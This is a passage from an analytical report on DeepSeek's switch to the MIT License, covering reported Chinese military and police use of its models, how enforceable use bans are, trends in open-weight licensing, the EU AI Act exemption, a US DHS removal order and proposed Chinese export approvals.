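*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same month by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, drew on a PLA procurement website. Over six months it found dozens of documents that explicitly specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents were a tiny share of the total. The two investigations overlap because Jamestown gave Reuters its findings early. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind those findings.

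Together, the two investigations make it very likely that parts of the Chinese military wanted DeepSeek's models and that some were using them. They don't prove that anyone broke the license, mainly because the terms depend on the version. The licenses for R1 and the March 2025 version of V3 allow military use, while the license for the original V3 forbids it. Neither investigation identifies which version each tender requested. A tender is also only a request, and the winning company could deliver a different version or nothing.

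Norinco's vehicle is the most plausible breach among the projects Reuters described. When the company unveiled it, R1 was only weeks old and the MIT version of V3 did not yet exist, so its engineers may well have started with a restricted model. But they could also have switched to R1, and the public description identifies the model only as "DeepSeek".

Some military papers name a specific DeepSeek version, but they are hard to rely on. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at a PLA artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3. The standard releases of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the researchers may have meant another model or confused the names.

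DeepSeek could also have given the military separate permission, since an owner can grant exceptions to its own license. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. If that included permission to use V3, the military would not have broken the license. Otherwise, to enforce the license, DeepSeek would have had to ask a Chinese court to stop the military from using V3, which it was very unlikely to do.

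Jamestown also found Chinese police testing DeepSeek for video surveillance and report writing. That alone would not violate even the older license, because DeepSeek had left out CompVis' ban on law enforcement uses.

### What bans can do without a lawsuit

A license term can influence people even if no court would uphold it. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that companies may obey a doubtful license to avoid an expensive dispute, even one they would probably win. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to honor contracts that the law would not enforce. The military ban may therefore have most affected companies with legal departments. A civilian software supplier whose lawyers read the V3 license would have had good reason to choose another model for a defense project.

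Cloud hosts could have made the bans more effective. A company that hosts V3 has a contract with each customer, can often see some of what the customer does, and can close the account. The license required the host to include the bans in those contracts, which gave it grounds to refuse a customer. Enforcement by hosts would not have worked with customers who ran the weights themselves, or with hosts that wanted the military as a customer.

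DeepSeek also used the license to state a norm. It wrote in the preamble that it sought "both the open and responsible downstream use" of the model, and its list of bans showed what it considered irresponsible. Such statements can affect which models buyers choose. McDuff and colleagues note that a French government center for digital regulation prefers open models whose licenses rule out unethical uses.

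Henderson and Lemley think developers should not rely much on these benefits. Restrictive terms can discourage honest researchers from testing a model's safety while doing little to stop people who mean harm. They can also mislead policymakers into believing that someone is policing misuse.

If the bans were as weak as Henderson and Lemley suggest, DeepSeek gave up little ability to enforce them in court by moving to the MIT License. It lost some influence over cautious companies and hosts, and it no longer stated in its license that military use was unacceptable. Cautious companies also gained the most from the change, because users who ignored the bans had never spent time or money complying with them.

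If a Chinese court would have upheld the bans, DeepSeek gave up more. For R1, it lost a possible contract claim against companies that took the weights directly from it, and a possible unfair-competition claim against rivals that stripped out the restrictions. It would struggle to bring the bans back for R1, since anyone with a copy can pass it on under the MIT License. DeepSeek keeps any claims the old license gave it over the original V3, but users can avoid them by switching to the March 2025 version.

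## Has the change shifted how others release open weights?

Many developers already used permissive licenses for open weights before R1, and several large ones have moved to them since. Others kept their restrictions or introduced new kinds. R1 may have encouraged some of the moves toward permissive terms, but there is little evidence that it caused them.

### What the counts show

In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of the licensed models, 12.1 percent had licenses with use restrictions, and 61.5 percent had open-source software licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4 percent had permissive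 licenses and 17.8 percent had custom licenses that include a use policy. Another 3.4 percent were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate use policy.

The two figures of about 61 percent match only by coincidence. The first is a share of licensed models, while the second is a share of all 500 models, including 75 with no explicit license. Of the 425 models with an explicit license, about 72 percent had permissive terms and 25 percent had use policies.

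Even with the same denominator, the two counts don't show a trend. The first study counts a hobbyist's modified model with ten downloads as much as Llama, while the second leaves it out. A few companies account for much of the top 500, and Qwen models alone make up 19.2 percent. The categories also differ. Chae and colleagues count some Creative Commons licenses and an NVIDIA license as permissive, while McDuff and colleagues include the copyleft GPL family in their open-source group.

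Chae and colleagues also write that DeepSeek applies its own license to its non-distilled models. By January 2026, that was wrong for R1 and every main model released since. If they classified those models that way, their figure for custom licenses is slightly too high.

The January 2024 count is a better starting point, because McDuff and colleagues made both it and the May 2025 count. Over those 16 months, the number of licensed models with use restrictions rose from about 42,000 to about 79,000, but their share of all licensed models fell from 24 to 12.1 percent because the number under other licenses grew faster. R1 had been out for only the last four months, so it is unlikely to explain most of the fall. The researchers also may not have sorted licenses in exactly the same way both times.

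Large developers influence these numbers because people who build on their models have to pass on the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues credit Llama 2, Gemma and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 with speeding up the adoption of restricted licenses. Dropping the restrictions has the opposite effect, because anyone who fine-tunes R1 can publish the result without them, which V3's license didn't allow. This is the most certain effect of DeepSeek's change on other people's releases, and it doesn't depend on DeepSeek having persuaded anyone.

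Some developers still wanted restrictions. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that generates responsible AI licenses from a menu of clauses. Users created 308 licenses between March 2024 and May 2025, at a rising rate, and research-only licenses were the most popular type. Users often chose clauses against disinformation but seldom chose those on warfare or bodily harm, so DeepSeek's blanket military ban was unusual even among people who wanted restrictions. Users may have skipped these clauses because they thought a text generator was unlikely to be used in those ways.

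### Who was permissive before and after R1

McDuff and colleagues list Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite as prominent model families without use restrictions, and all four had permissively licensed models before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek relied on Qwen's permissive licensing for its Qwen-based distilled models.

The table compares the terms that several developers used before and after R1.

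| Developer | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 for many models, research-only terms for others | Renewed its commitment to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models in January 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Apache 2.0 for most sizes of Qwen2.5, its own license for the largest | Apache 2.0 for all the open Qwen3 models of April 2025 |
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since GPT-2 | Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August 2025 |
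| Google (Gemma) | Its own terms with a list of prohibited uses | The same for Gemma 3, then Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026 |
| Meta (Llama) | Its own license with a use policy and a limit of 700 million users | The same approach for Llama 4 in April 2025 |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Its own license with use restrictions | Its own license, which for Hunyuan-A13B excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea |
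| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | No major open-weight language model | A modified MIT License for Kimi K2 in July 2025 |

Google and OpenAI are the developers most likely to have followed DeepSeek. Google gave up a list of prohibited uses much like the one DeepSeek had dropped 15 months earlier. OpenAI had no earlier restrictions to drop, but it could have written its own license, as Meta did.

A developer can release a model under a permissive license and still have rules about its use. Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen that neither the model cards nor the licenses mention. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy conflicts with Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without use conditions and lists all the conditions for redistribution. A user who has complied with Apache 2.0 could reasonably say they never agreed to anything else.

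Some other licenses set conditions that are not about misuse. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 keeps the MIT text and bans no particular use, but it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in their product. Meta withheld its Llama 4 license from people and companies based in the European Union because the models can process images. This was most likely a response to European regulation.

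The newest evidence is mixed. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, published in October, Brand and Lambert (2026) found it notable that DeepSeek was still using MIT when "licenses seem to become more bespoke and exclusionary". They follow new open models closely, but this was an impression, and they gave no count. The same issue includes Beam, a model that the American company Reflection released under Apache 2.0. They call it the strongest open American model with a permissive license.

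### Did R1 cause any of this?

Mistral renewed its commitment to Apache 2.0 ten days after R1 came out, in a post that also praised DeepSeek's recent models. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. OpenAI released gpt-oss six months later.

Altman's remark is good evidence that competition from R1 made OpenAI more willing to publish weights. It is weaker evidence about the license, because he was discussing whether to release models at all. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0, which Mistral and Qwen had been using for longer than DeepSeek had used MIT. Mistral's post is ambiguous too, because ten days is a short time to rethink a licensing policy and the company had started out with Apache 2.0 in 2023.

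Developers had other reasons to choose permissive terms. Those that want others to build on their models have to compete with Qwen, Mistral and one another, and a company's lawyers can approve a familiar license quickly. This pressure existed before R1, though the release of such a capable model under MIT presumably increased it. Google's change is also hard to attribute to DeepSeek, because by April 2026 Gemma had many permissively licensed rivals.

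Open-weight licenses have not all moved in one direction. Stability AI tightened its terms for Stable Diffusion and then partly loosened them, all before R1. The first versions, in 2022, had the CreativeML license from which DeepSeek's text descends. Stability AI allowed commercial use of its main 2023 model but released a faster version for non-commercial use only. It released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under non-commercial terms in June 2024, and a month later, after users protested, it switched to a license that is free for businesses with under $1 million in annual revenue. Its need for revenue and its users' complaints are enough to explain both changes.

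R1 therefore probably strengthened an existing shift toward permissive licenses, mostly among developers who wanted wide adoption. But others didn't feel obliged to follow, as Meta, Tencent and Moonshot show.

### Why R1 is still not "open source AI"

Headlines often call R1 open source, and the MIT License is an open-source license, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under that definition, everyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must publish the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data it can't lawfully share.

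R1 meets the first requirement. DeepSeek also published a paper describing its methods, but not the full training code or a detailed account of the data. The original V3 had the same gaps, and its license also did not allow use for any purpose. Switching to MIT removed only the restriction on use.

Even full compliance would not let everyone run R1. The weights take up nearly 700 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The United Nations University's rector writes in his foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) that people may lack the computing power, data or expertise to use an openly licensed system. He adds that no AI system has yet been recognized under the international standard for digital public goods, a certification for open technology that serves development goals.

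### The European Union's exemption

The license matters more under the EU's AI Act, which uses a looser test. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It exempts models under a free and open-source license if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers don't have to publish the training data, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained on.

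In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of terms that disqualify a license:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistributing the model
- conditions that apply once a product reaches a certain number of users
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial license for particular uses

Llama's limit of 700 million users fits the third example. The DeepSeek License has none of these terms, so V3's position was less clear. DeepSeek would have had to argue that the license's eleven bans, including an undefined one on "inappropriate content", left users free enough for it to count as open source. DeepSeek doesn't have to argue this for R1, which uses the MIT License.

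The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A standard estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The extra training for R1 was small by comparison, so R1 could benefit from the exemption, but a much larger successor would not qualify, whatever its license.

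### The US order against DeepSeek

Governments can also restrict models that carry no use restrictions. On 20 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published notice 2026-21447 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice made public a months-old order for federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) give the order's original release date as 24 July, but Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the secretary's letter in the notice to 26 June.

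The order is based on a 2018 law on risks in the government's supply chain, which is unrelated to copyright or contract, so DeepSeek's license gives an agency no defense. The order doesn't cover national security systems. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), it doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek either. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, such orders bind organizations outside the government only if they are contractors or subcontractors to which an order applies.

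Most of the reasons in the order concern DeepSeek's own service. The department warns that employees' prompts could end up on DeepSeek's servers in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain data from companies. The service also collects personal information through accounts. None of this happens when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own servers. The only stated risk that clearly concerns the weights themselves is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order still makes no exception for models that agencies run themselves.

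The order also extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it doesn't define. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example sells its aircraft maintenance model to the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian agency. If the product contains fine-tuned R1 weights, the order very likely covers it. If the firm instead trained a different model on R1's answers, the product contains nothing made by DeepSeek, but the firm did use R1 to develop it. On the broadest reading, the order would even cover ordinary software written with help from a DeepSeek model.

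Unlike the DeepSeek License, the order contains no test of whether a new model is meant to perform similarly. Brand and Lambert raise the same problem with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek models, and ask whether agencies will have to remove those too. If the department adopted the broad reading, it would affect American suppliers that had followed the MIT License exactly.

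Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order if they have a "compelling justification", such as a threat to an essential function. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't specify how to count the 60 days.

DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer named in the order, as Johnson points out, so the order doesn't remove Alibaba's Qwen models from agencies. An agency that wants an open-weight model must now check who made it as well as its license terms.

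### China's proposed export approvals

China may add its own controls. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed that companies get government approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert report that open-source technologies would be approved automatically, and they consider the alarm overblown. Sources they trust told them that the ministry may be more concerned about foreign takeovers of Chinese AI companies, such as the sale of the startup Manus. Others worry that even with automatic approval, the government would have a process it could later tighten.

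Much depends on what the ministry counts as open source. If an MIT or Apache license is enough, DeepSeek's current terms would help it keep publishing abroad, and returning to its old license could make approval less certain. If the ministry also required training code and data, as the Open Source Initiative does, R1 and its successors would not qualify. The approvals would apply to future exports, and China could do little about copies of R1 that people abroad have already downloaded.
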